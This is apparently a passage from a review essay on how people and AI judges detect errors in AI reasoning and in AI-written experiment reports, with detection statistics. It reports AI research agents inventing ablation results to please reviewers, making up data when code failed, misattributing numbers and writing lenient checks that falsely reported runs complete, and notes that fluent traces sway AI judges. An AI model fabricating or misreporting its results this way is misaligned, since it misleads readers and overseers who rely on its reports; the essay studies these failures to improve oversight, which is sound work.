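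People gave higher probabilities that an answer was right when the explanation was longer, but they did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better. The average AUROC of their estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence, and the paper's statistical test moderately favours no difference. These AUROCs correspond to *d′* values of roughly 0.14 and 0.25 (√2 × *z*(AUROC)). In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, people's *d′* was between 0.3 and 0.4, while that of the models' internal confidence reached about 0.9 to 1.1, so the internal confidence contained information about errors that the explanations did not convey.

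The wording of an explanation could convey some of the model's internal confidence. People's estimates of whether an answer was right closely followed phrases such as "I am not sure", although the experiment assigned these phrases without regard to correctness. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This analysis simulated matched wording using existing data and did not test people with a system that produces it. People's own answers to the questions also did not become more accurate. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helps only if that confidence tends to be higher when the answer is right.

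A confident tone may discourage people from looking for errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 online workers one case each, with a picture, a short moral scenario, an AI's reasoning about it and a verdict, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. In three quarters of the conditions, the researchers had introduced an error by removing a necessary step, inserting a contradiction or inventing a detail. They also varied the tone with words such as "perhaps" or "definitely".

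People flagged an error in 50.4% of cases with a hedged tone, 47.0% with a neutral one and 40.5% with a confident one. Park and colleagues interpret the drop as reduced error detection, but some of it could be a drop in false alarms, which would be an improvement. The averages seem to include cases with sound reasoning, since people flagged about 58% of the flawed cases on average, more than the figure for any of the three tones. The paper reports the largest effect for missing steps, so people probably did miss some errors because of the tone, but these figures don't establish whether they became worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning (a lower *d′*).

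The kind of error mattered much more. People flagged 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details, but only 39.4% of missing steps. They also flagged 15.5% of cases with sound reasoning. That gives a *d′* of about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.7 for missing steps. Missing steps were also the most common fault when Park and colleagues examined reasoning that six models had produced on their own.

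Readers also judged the reasoning partly by its conclusion. When the reasoning was sound, they flagged an error in 4% of cases where the verdict matched the consensus of earlier annotators and in 27% of cases where it didn't. A reader who already likes a conclusion may scrutinize the argument for it less, however it is written.

More structure does not necessarily make errors easier to find. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through university classes and showed them GPT-5's solutions in six formats. Some solutions had one planted error. People picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time in a plain step-by-step solution, but only 57.1% of the time in a format that sets out a plan before carrying it out. Slightly more people named the plan-first format as their favourite than the step-by-step one.

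The paper also reports more false alarms for the planned format, at 19.2% against 7.7%. That is probably about five false alarms against two, too few to support a conclusion. The difference in finding the faulty step is large enough to take seriously, even in a study this small. However, the formats came from different prompts, so the solutions differed in length and wording as well as structure.

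Long reasoning traces are hard to test with human participants, who may not read them. For *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), researchers judged Gemini 2.5 Pro's full reasoning too long to use. They had a model condense the reasoning into three reasons, written as if it were working through the problem in the moment. Participants in such an experiment respond to a polished imitation of a trace, without most of the dead ends and repetitions.

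### Expert readers

Most of these participants were students or members of the public judging general questions. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who could not check the answers. Specialists reading a report in their own field can check some of it, so their *d′* values would probably be higher than those above. Length and tone may also affect experts less, because they can draw on their knowledge of the field.

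In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos, after researchers had planted errors in some of it. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct outputs. They therefore accepted 56% of the errors and 90% of the correct outputs, which on the same scale gives a *d′* of 1.13 and a *c* of −0.72. They told correct outputs from errors far better than the participants judging exam problems did, but they were also much more willing to accept outputs, so they let through about the same share of errors.

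The experts did not always act on the errors they noticed. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI's output contained a planted error and 17% where it was correct. The study did not test AI output without explanations, so it can't show whether the AI's reasoning helped or hurt.

Experts can also defer to advice that comes with no reasoning. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Experience helped a great deal but did not remove the effect. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

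Another medical review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check independently. It also reports that explanations don't consistently reduce this deference and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. If the same holds for research, experts would defer most on the parts of a report that are hardest to check, such as the explanation of why a method worked.

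There is little direct evidence on how a model's reasoning affects experts. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that earlier studies of physicians mostly measured whether the AI's diagnoses were correct and neglected how its explanations influenced physicians' decisions. For readers of technical reports, the most useful experiment would give specialists the same right and wrong conclusions with and without a reasoning trace, and include errors of omission as well as contradictions.

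Mathematicians have reason to doubt that their usual reading habits will protect them from errors in AI-written papers. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), an essay on AI in mathematics, lists cues that help them judge whether a paper is reliable, such as the quality of the writing, the use of standard techniques and the care taken with unusual cases. It quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who is less motivated to read an AI-written paper properly because the AI aimed for what is plausible rather than what it believed to be true.

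A cue raises *d′*, the signal-detection measure of how well experts tell sound papers from flawed ones, only if it appears more often in the sound ones. Careful writing has probably been such a cue because it takes effort, and people who make that effort tend to check their arguments too. But a model can write about a flawed proof as carefully as about a sound one, so an expert who relied on the writing would be worse at judging AI-written papers than human ones, even with the same knowledge of the subject. The essay gives no measurements to support this argument. Testing it would require experts to judge sound and flawed papers of both kinds without knowing who wrote them.

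## Whether AI judges can spot wrong answers that come with reasoning

Experts have time to read only a small share of what models write, so developers often use AI judges for work that no checker can grade. The judges' verdicts determine benchmark scores and sometimes serve as rewards in training. If a judge accepts a wrong answer because the argument for it is fluent, the model looks better than it is and may learn to write fluent arguments for wrong answers.

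AI judges often have a reference answer to compare with. In *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public law exams, they grade essays against a model solution and credit a different line of argument only if it is legally sound. A new research result has no model solution, so the judge has only its own knowledge, any evidence it receives, and the text itself. The text can mislead the judge, because AI judges tend to favour answers that are long, well formatted and free of expressed doubt, according to research reviewed in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026).

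### The same answers with and without a reasoning trace

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested ten AI judges on 500 questions from Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. Each judge assessed another model's answers, once without the reasoning trace and once with it. The judges had no answer key and gave their verdicts without reasoning first. They replied "certain" if they were sure the answer was right and "uncertain" if not, so a rejection may mean only that the judge had doubts.

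The table shows results for answers by Qwen3-8B, only 23% of which were right. The first three columns of figures are percentages, and each cell gives the result without the trace, then with it. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures. *d′* measures how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, and *c* separately measures how strict the judge is, with lower values for a judge that accepts more answers.

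| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84 → 96 | 50 → 86 | 58 → 33 | 1.02 → 0.65 | −0.50 → −1.39 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 75 → 85 | 19 → 57 | 79 → 53 | 1.54 → 0.87 | 0.10 → −0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 89 → 83 | 30 → 29 | 74 → 74 | 1.73 → 1.51 | −0.35 → −0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91 → 75 | 45 → 23 | 63 → 76 | 1.49 → 1.40 | −0.62 → 0.03 |
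| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91 → 56 | 29 → 8 | 76 → 84 | 1.88 → 1.59 | −0.37 → 0.64 |

The weaker judges accepted far more wrong answers when given the trace. Tu and colleagues illustrate this with a question about who the girl is in Green Day's "21 Guns". Qwen3-8B's trace first places the song on *American Idiot* instead of *21st Century Breakdown*. It then recalls a fan who took part in the video, includes a step to check the name, confirms it and answers "Amanda Kessel". The answer key gives Lisa Stelly. The trace is consistent after its first error, so a judge would not catch the mistake by looking for contradictions. It would need to know the right album or the woman's name.

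The stronger judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more correct verdicts with the trace. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use reasoning as evidence, but the judges' *d′*, which measures how well they tell right answers from wrong ones, did not rise. They became stricter, which raised their accuracy because 77% of the answers were wrong. A judge that rejected every answer would have scored 77%. Once Claude saw the trace, it rejected 44% of the right answers.

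*d′* fell for all ten judges on these questions, though most of the individual drops are small enough to be chance. On HotpotQA, it fell for six judges and rose for three. That count leaves out the tenth judge, whose row repeats some of another judge's figures. So there is little sign that traces helped any judge tell right answers from wrong ones, and some sign that they hurt.

A judge's overall accuracy can also rise while it accepts more wrong answers. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B judged 75% of answers correctly without the trace and 95% with it. But the share of wrong answers it accepted also rose, from 40% to 87%. Its accuracy improved because 94% of the answers were right and, with the trace, it accepted nearly every answer.

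### Smooth reasoning and stronger writers

The judges were reacting at least partly to how smoothly the trace read. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the traces, such as one stating that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days. When the sentences came at the start, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%. Since 45% of the answers in this test were right, it must have rejected more than half of the right answers when the irrelevant sentences were added there. At the end of the trace, the same sentences lowered the rate only to 39%. Making the sentences false usually lowered acceptance further, but more false sentences did not consistently have a larger effect.

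If so, answers from models that write better should be harder to judge. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning traces, even the strong judges accepted most of the wrong answers if they saw the traces. GPT-4o accepted 17% of the wrong answers without the trace and 87% with it, and its *d′* fell from 2.50 to 0.68. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 12% without the trace and 63% with it.

The size of this change is doubtful, though. On GSM8K without traces, GPT-4o rejected 34% of DeepSeek-V3.1's right answers but only 6% of Qwen3-8B's. The right answer to a GSM8K problem is the same number for both models, so the judges may have seen the two models' answers in different forms. A difference in form would affect the figures without traces, but it would not easily explain why GPT-4o, when shown the traces, accepted 87% of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers and only 29% of Qwen3-8B's.

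### Explanations that the judge can check against an image

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 AI judges on questions about images, so they could check answers against the image rather than rely only on memory, as they must with trivia. Each judge saw a chart, a medical scan or an everyday picture, with a question about it and a proposed answer. Of the 180 answers, 96 were wrong. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the answers and their explanations, which were 80 to 100 words long.

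AI judges rejected an average of 42.4% of wrong answers when no explanation was given and 29.7% when an ordinary explanation was included, a fall of 12.7 percentage points. The fall was 13.8 points when the explanation was the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini had written while answering. Rewriting the reasoning with 41 persuasion techniques, including flattery and threats, did not lower the rejection rate further, and the average fall was 12.5 points.

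The judges also rejected fewer right answers. The table shows the effect of an ordinary explanation on the average and on six of the judges, with rejection rates in percent.

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in *d′* | Change in *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 | 42.4 → 29.7 | 23.3 → 12.6 | +0.04 | −0.39 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6 → 17.7 | 20.7 → 4.8 | +0.16 | −0.77 |
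| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.7 → 13.5 | 7.1 → 4.8 | +0.03 | −0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 → 27.1 | 9.5 → 8.3 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6 → 33.0 | 6.1 → 7.1 | −0.28 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5 → 67.7 | 9.5 → 10.7 | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1 → 38.5 | 22.6 → 16.7 | +0.50 | +0.04 |

On average, the explanations made judges more willing to accept answers, but not clearly better or worse at telling right from wrong. The 95% interval for the change in *c* was −0.50 to −0.29, and for the change in *d′* it was −0.16 to +0.26. The share of correct verdicts fell by less than two percentage points, because judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

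Explanations had a much larger effect on the eight open models, whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 percentage points. The rate fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary models. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with an explanation. There were only 96 wrong answers, so these increases amount to about six answers for Gemini and ten for Luna. Luna still accepted more than 60% of the wrong answers.

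Two controls show that the judges respond to what an explanation supports, not just to extra text. A vague paragraph about "key visual elements" made them very slightly stricter, while an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter, raising *c* by 0.95. Persuasive explanations swayed the judges even on 70 easy questions that they answered with 93% accuracy themselves, lowering their rejection rate for planted wrong answers from 84% to about 77%.

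Telling AI judges to be conservative helped only a little. In a test of ten judges that were shown persuasive explanations, the instruction raised the share of wrong answers they rejected from 24% to 30%, compared with 40% when they saw no explanation. It also raised the share of right answers they rejected from 11% to 14%.

### Judges' confidence in their own verdicts

A fallible AI judge would still be useful if it gave its wrong verdicts low confidence, because people could then review those cases. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 9,852 items covering false facts, invented facts, claims that a supplied source doesn't support, internal contradictions and ignored instructions. It compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with five decision models, which choose between fixed verdicts and give each a probability instead of writing text.

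All six models were overconfident. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 16 percentage points for GPT-6 Sol, 18 for GPT-6 Luna and 4 to 12 for the other four. The figures are not fully comparable, because GPT-6 Sol estimated its own confidence while the decision models' interfaces returned probabilities.

GPT-6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts contained 69% of its errors. People who reviewed just the other 12% would see only 31% of the errors.

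GPT-6 Sol's miss rate depended heavily on the material. When it could compare a response with a supplied source, it missed 6% of the responses with unsupported content but flagged 29% of the sound ones. In a set of step-by-step solutions, it missed 63% of those that annotators had marked as contradictory and flagged 7% of the others. That set has only 89 contradictory solutions, and annotators also applied the label to some incoherent reasoning. Still, this is a poor result for a recent model, since judging a reasoning trace requires spotting contradictions.

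Adding judges doesn't reliably solve the problem, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one decision model made when grading health advice. Three language models repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. In the study's main comparison, the three models' median verdict never beat the best single judge. *GPBam* cites a more encouraging result from German exam scripts, where three pooled judges agreed with expert marks better than the best single judge did. However, those judges had the full grading context.

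### How far stronger judges help, and without an answer key

Ordinary explanations mislead stronger judges less. On a second set of image questions, adding an explanation lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by at most 4.2 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with about 20 points for the open models. The three stronger judges also rejected no more right answers than they did without an explanation, so their *d′* held steady or rose slightly.

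But on the main set, Cai and colleagues gave these judges explanations written by small or fast models. The results for DeepSeek-V3.1's traces suggest that a judge's resistance to being misled also depends on the model that wrote the explanation, and the models that write the most convincing arguments improve alongside the judges. The fairest test would give leading judges explanations written by leading models.

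A better test would also let the judges reason at length, since Cai and colleagues ran the proprietary judges at their lowest reasoning settings. Six open models gave wrong answers with an ordinary explanation an average rating of 73 out of 100 when told to think step by step before giving a verdict, and 70 when not. Those models are much weaker than the leading reasoning models, so this result is little evidence of what a strong judge could do with more time.

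All these experiments used questions with known answers, which the judges could not see. There is no strong reason to expect judges to do better where nobody knows the answer. Tu and colleagues point out that checking a chain of reasoning usually takes more ability than checking its final answer, so a judge that can't assess the answer is unlikely to assess the reasoning reliably. Without an answer key, developers would also have to work out any correction to the judge on another task. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that the earlier studies it reviews had not tested whether a correction to a judge's confidence transfers in this way.

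The exact figures probably don't carry over to answers that can't be checked. A developer can hide the reasoning trace and show the judge only the answer to a trivia question, but this doesn't work for a claim about why an experiment worked, because the argument is most of what there is to judge. When Cai and colleagues merged the answer and explanation into one passage, as in ordinary prose, the explanation raised six open judges' ratings of wrong answers by 23 points out of 100, compared with 14 when the two were separate.

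Giving the judge evidence is more promising. When Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones, *d′* fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition, so judges use evidence even while an explanation sways them. For a report on an experiment, the logs are the nearest equivalent of the image.

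## Numbers in AI-written experiment reports that the records do not support

People who read a report of an experiment usually see only the text, not the code, the logs or the discarded runs. A human author has at least seen these and can answer questions about them. When an AI agent (a model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools) runs the experiment and writes the report, perhaps no person has seen them.

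In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) report this problem in their own system, which takes a published paper and its code, changes the method until it beats the original, and writes a new paper about the result. The system then revises the draft in response to comments from AI reviewers. When a reviewer asked for more ablation studies, which remove part of a method to see how much it contributes, the system often made up the results, and the draft's review score went up. The reviewers had only the manuscript, and Miyai and colleagues concluded that such reviewers cannot detect a mismatch between a paper and its actual results.

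Telling the system not to invent results was not enough. Giving it well-organised summaries of the real results helped more, but two of the three selected papers still described experiments that never took place. The invented experiments were in secondary analyses, which readers are less likely to look at than the main results. An AI reviewer scored some rejected drafts higher than the paper selected over them, even though those drafts contained more false numbers and claims.

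Sometimes the number is real but the text misdescribes what it measures. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested two AI research systems on a classification task with 20% or 30% of the test labels deliberately made wrong, so even a perfect method should score only about 80% or 70%. In 20 runs, one system, The AI Scientist v2, reported three scores of 100% and one of 97%. It had sometimes cut down the supplied dataset or made a new one, and its papers did not always say so.

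Such faults are much easier to find with access to the records. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), an analysis of AI research and peer review, reports results from a later version of the same study. On a balanced set of cases, audits of the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Audits that also used the records of the work were right 81.5% of the time.

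The best-known figure for invented results comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, May 2025), which reported that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. That is eight of ten machine-learning tasks, so the confidence interval is wide (44% to 97%), and all ten were attempted by Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. When its code failed to run, the agent often made up plausible data, even when told not to. Human reviewers caught some of these cases from the text. One noticed that random sampling had scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. An AI judge with access to the code and logs caught more.

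More recent AI reviewers also make good use of code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* family journals praised several AI reviewers for finding discrepancies in the code. One scientist thought the AI reviewers did better than the human ones only in this respect. The blindness that Miyai and colleagues described therefore comes at least partly from what the reviewer is given.

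### Fifteen open research problems

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave an AI judge the full records of research done by AI agents. Ten scientists, most of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Each of nine agents attempted all 15 problems, with the original paper, its code and data, internet access and no time limit. Each of the 135 submissions consisted of a paper, its code and the logs.

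The judge, GPT-6 Astra, answered a list of specific questions about each submission, grouped into three gates. The integrity gate includes questions such as whether the paper's numbers match the logs and whether the code matches the paper's description of it. The completeness gate covers the required files and records. The scientific merit gate covers whether the work meets the conditions that the scientist set in advance. A submission passes a gate only if it passes every question in it. The judge graded each submission four times, and a submission passed a question only if it did so in at least three gradings.

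Only 21 submissions passed the integrity gate. One of these, by GPT-6 Astra, also passed the completeness gate, and none passed all three gates. The table shows the results for integrity.

| Agent | Submissions passing every integrity question (of 15) | Submissions passing at least 90% of them (of 15) | Integrity questions passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 88.7 |
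| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4 |

Agents differ widely, even when they come from the same developer. Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 90% of the integrity questions, while Claude Opus 5 passed about 60%.

The all-or-nothing rule makes the gaps look even larger. There were about 18 integrity questions per submission. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each one independently would pass all 18 about 15% of the time, and an agent with a 65% chance would do so about once in 2,300 attempts. The six zeros in the table therefore mean that every paper by those agents had at least one fault that the judge considered a failure of integrity, not that the papers were mostly false.

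Of the 114 submissions that failed, the judge found that 90 had a mismatch between paper and code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that was never done. Only two presented values typed into the program as if the program had computed them.

Agents often missed such faults because their checks were too lenient. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four kinds of mathematical function at two settings each, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked for completed runs against the script's list instead of the original plan. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs were missing. Lee and colleagues found some form of lenient checking in 58 of the 64 submissions whose working records they inspected.

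### Real numbers in the wrong place

A failed integrity question doesn't show whether the agent invented a number or computed it for something else. To separate these cases, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 158 of the 211 numbers to the right entry in the agent's files. Of the other 53 numbers, 47 were misattributed, meaning they appeared in the files only as the result of a different experiment, metric or run. The remaining six did not appear at all. After weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed.

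One paper, for example, reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method. In quantum computing, fidelity measures how close a state is to the intended one. In the agent's files, that value comes from a run of the baseline, the method used for comparison. The number is plausible, so a reader would have no reason to doubt it. A reviewer who searched the files for 0.9992 would find it and might take that as confirmation.

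Other papers reported a standard deviation as an average error, or one run's result as the average of three runs. In one case, the reported multiplier of 1.57 appeared in the files only as a time of 1.57 seconds.

This last case shows a weakness in the estimate of four in five. The label "wrong source" means only that the number occurs elsewhere in the files, and the agent may not have taken it from there. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered the last digits of numbers in the papers, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore often match something too, and annotators could label it as misattributed. The baseline's fidelity is a convincing case of misattribution, but the time in seconds may be a coincidence. The six missing numbers were not necessarily invented. Some came from earlier publications, and the agent may have calculated others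 without saving them.

The official judge's verdicts are separate evidence that wholesale invention was rare. The judge gave failing verdicts on 52% of questions about whether the paper matched the code and 38% of questions about tracing numbers, but on only 1% of questions about hard-coded values. Many of the mismatches were small. One paper claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten random starting points when the agent had used nine.

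People misattribute numbers too. Yao and colleagues probably did so in a table that seems to report their models' accuracies as the accuracies of probes. Nobody has labelled human-written papers in the same way as these submissions, so the results can't show whether agents make this error more often than people.

### Tracing a number to its source

A simple automatic test that searches the files for each reported value wrongly accepted between 87% and 95% of the numbers that the annotators had found to be misattributed or missing. Chance matches are common because the files contain so many values. If 10,000 values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about ten will round to any given three-decimal figure.

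Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also tests whether a matching value has the right label. It uses fixed rules and no language model:

1. Extract each number from the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. Keep the words around it or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
2. List every number in the result files that programs wrote during the experiments, with its label and file name. Leave out the agent's code, notes and the paper itself.
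3. Find the listed values that round to the number in the paper. Ignore those in bulk data, such as long lists of raw measurements.
4. Score each match by how many words its label shares with the text around the number in the paper, and keep the highest score.
5. Repeat the search with up to ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number. For 0.8749, they run from 0.8739 to 0.8759.
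6. Certify the number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score.

If *C* is the set of words around the number in the paper and *E* the set of words in the label and file name, the score is

score = |*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|).

Suppose the text has nine different words, the label has four, and three appear in both. Together they have ten different words, so the score is 3/√(10 × 9), or about 0.32. A long label that shares only a few common words with the text scores lower.

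One paper gave the entropy of half a chain of particles as 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 in an output file, labelled as half-chain entropy in bits. This match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result. The annotators agreed with both decisions.

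The two tests guard against different errors. On the labelled numbers, requiring a good score raised the share of accepted numbers that were traceable from 77% to 92%. Adding the decoys did not raise it further, but they help the checker reject numbers that an agent might invent. The checker accepted 18.9% of deliberately altered values when it used the score alone, and 1.3% when it also used the decoys.

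The checker certified 85 of the labelled numbers, and annotators had traced 78 of them (92%, with a 95% interval of 84% to 97%). The sample was chosen to include many certified numbers, but across all the results in the papers, the checker would certify only about 23%.

A certified number is therefore very likely to come from the right place in the records. Annotators could also trace most of the uncertified numbers, an estimated 57% in one sample and 72% in the other, so an uncertified number is not necessarily wrong. Certification shows only that the paper reports the experiment's recorded result, not that the experiment was sound.

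A language model can cover more of a paper than the checker but accepts more unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same text and candidate entries that the annotators had seen. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. The two work well together. Both accepted 52 of the 129 numbers kept aside for the comparison, and 51 of those were traceable.

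These results depend on labels assigned by two of the paper's authors. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both labelled, but only after the first annotator had revised four labels that broke the written rules. When the same annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers, a quarter of the labels changed, always towards "wrong source". The true share of unsupported numbers may therefore be higher than the labelled share.

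### Differences between agents, and a possible remedy

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on the 14,577 numbers in 99 of the 135 submissions. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents.

They conclude that the two OpenAI agents' numbers are more traceable, not just easier for the checker to process. They base this on the labelled sample, where the checker certified about half of the traceable numbers, both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the other agents combined. But the sampling plan aimed for about 40% certified numbers from each agent, which would make these two figures similar in any case. If the checker had found only half of GPT-5.6 Sol's traceable numbers, it could not have certified 63% of all that agent's numbers with so few errors. So part of the gap probably comes from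 how clearly the agents label their files.

This matters most for Claude Opus 5.5, which passed about 90% of the judge's integrity questions even though the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge had only two or three questions per submission about tracing numbers, so it may have examined a few headline figures that were right and missed errors elsewhere. Or the checker may have failed to recognise numbers that the records support. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of the uncertified numbers and found evidence for both explanations. Some were traceable but stood in sentences crowded with other numbers, while others appeared in no file.

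If most unsupported numbers are misattributions, agents could avoid many of them by inserting values into the paper directly from labelled result files. Miyai and colleagues found that automatically converting ablation results into tables greatly reduced copying errors. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that stores its results in a fixed place so that code can look them up during the writing stage. Volunteers who reviewed 140 of the system's papers still found recurring integrity issues.

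Automatic insertion also doesn't prevent errors where the program looks up the wrong entry or the text misdescribes it. All of Claude Opus 4.8's papers in *Into the Unknown* failed the integrity gate, including one with 355 inserted values, though that paper may have failed for reasons other than its numbers.

### Why a single integrity rate can mislead

In *Into the Unknown*, 21 of 135 submissions (16%) passed on integrity, but this rate depends heavily on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and questions. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The two judges agreed on 22 submissions. Of the other eight, Opus 5.5 alone passed seven and GPT-6 Astra alone passed one.

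These 30 submissions are not a random sample, so neither 20% nor 40% estimates the rate for the whole benchmark. But Opus 5.5 passed 5 of the 6 submissions that GPT-6 Astra had passed and 7 of the 24 that Astra had failed. At those rates, Opus 5.5 would pass roughly 50 of the 135 submissions, so changing the judge could more than double the headline figure.

It isn't clear which judge is more accurate. GPT-6 Astra's four gradings led to different integrity verdicts for only 11 of the 135 submissions, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Lee and colleagues also compared its verdicts with the scientists' comments, and it agreed with all 41 comments on whether a paper had met its research goal. But the scientists hadn't checked the papers against the logs, so the agreement is little evidence that the judge's integrity verdicts are correct.

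The judges may also favour models from their own company. GPT-6 Astra gave its own papers the best marks. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, though that difference could be due to chance. Both judges found the fewest integrity failures in OpenAI's submissions and the most in the open-weight models' submissions, so the ranking of these groups seems more reliable than the pass rates. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so the models alone may not explain the gap between them.

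The rate also depends on the rule for passing. If a submission needed to pass only 90% of the integrity questions, GPT-6 Astra's own verdicts would give a rate of 23% instead of 16%.

Whether the rate counts papers or individual numbers matters even more. The submissions the checker processed averaged 147 numbers each. If only 1% of numbers were unsupported and the errors were independent, about 77% of papers of that length would contain at least one unsupported number. Readers need the share of papers with an unsupported number to decide whether to trust a whole paper, and the share of numbers that are unsupported to decide whether to use a single number from it.

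Rates from different studies are harder still to compare. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a rate of 34.2% for failures and flawed outputs in SciIntegrity-Bench, but that test deliberately put agents in situations where honesty conflicted with finishing the task. Chen and colleagues' figure of 80% counts tasks whose results came from synthetic or placeholder data. In *Into the Unknown*, 84% of submissions failed the integrity gate, but a submission could fail for giving the wrong number of training runs. The similarity of these two figures therefore does not show that agents had failed to improve since 2025.

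## Conclusions in AI-written experiment reports that the results do not support

A report can draw a wrong conclusion even when every number in it is real and attributed to the right run. The mistake is then in the inference from the results to the conclusion, so checking the numbers against the logs will not reveal it.

### A hypothetical gain of 0.6 points

Take an invented case. An AI agent tests a new method for training a language model. It trains the model three times with the new method and three times with the baseline, each time from a different random starting point. The agent's report contains three sentences:

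1. Over three runs each, the method averaged 78.4% accuracy and the baseline 77.8%.
2. The method therefore improves accuracy.
3. It does so by making the model pay more attention to rare words, which carry much of a sentence's meaning and which the baseline tends to neglect.

The first sentence is true. Whether the second follows depends on how much the scores vary between runs. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points in each group, then

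standard error of the difference = √(0.5²/3 + 0.5²/3) ≈ 0.4 points.

The gain is only about 1.5 times its standard error. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in five. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 1.7, so the results are weak evidence that the method helps and no stronger evidence that it has no effect. Having an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.6 points would take about 12 runs of each method.

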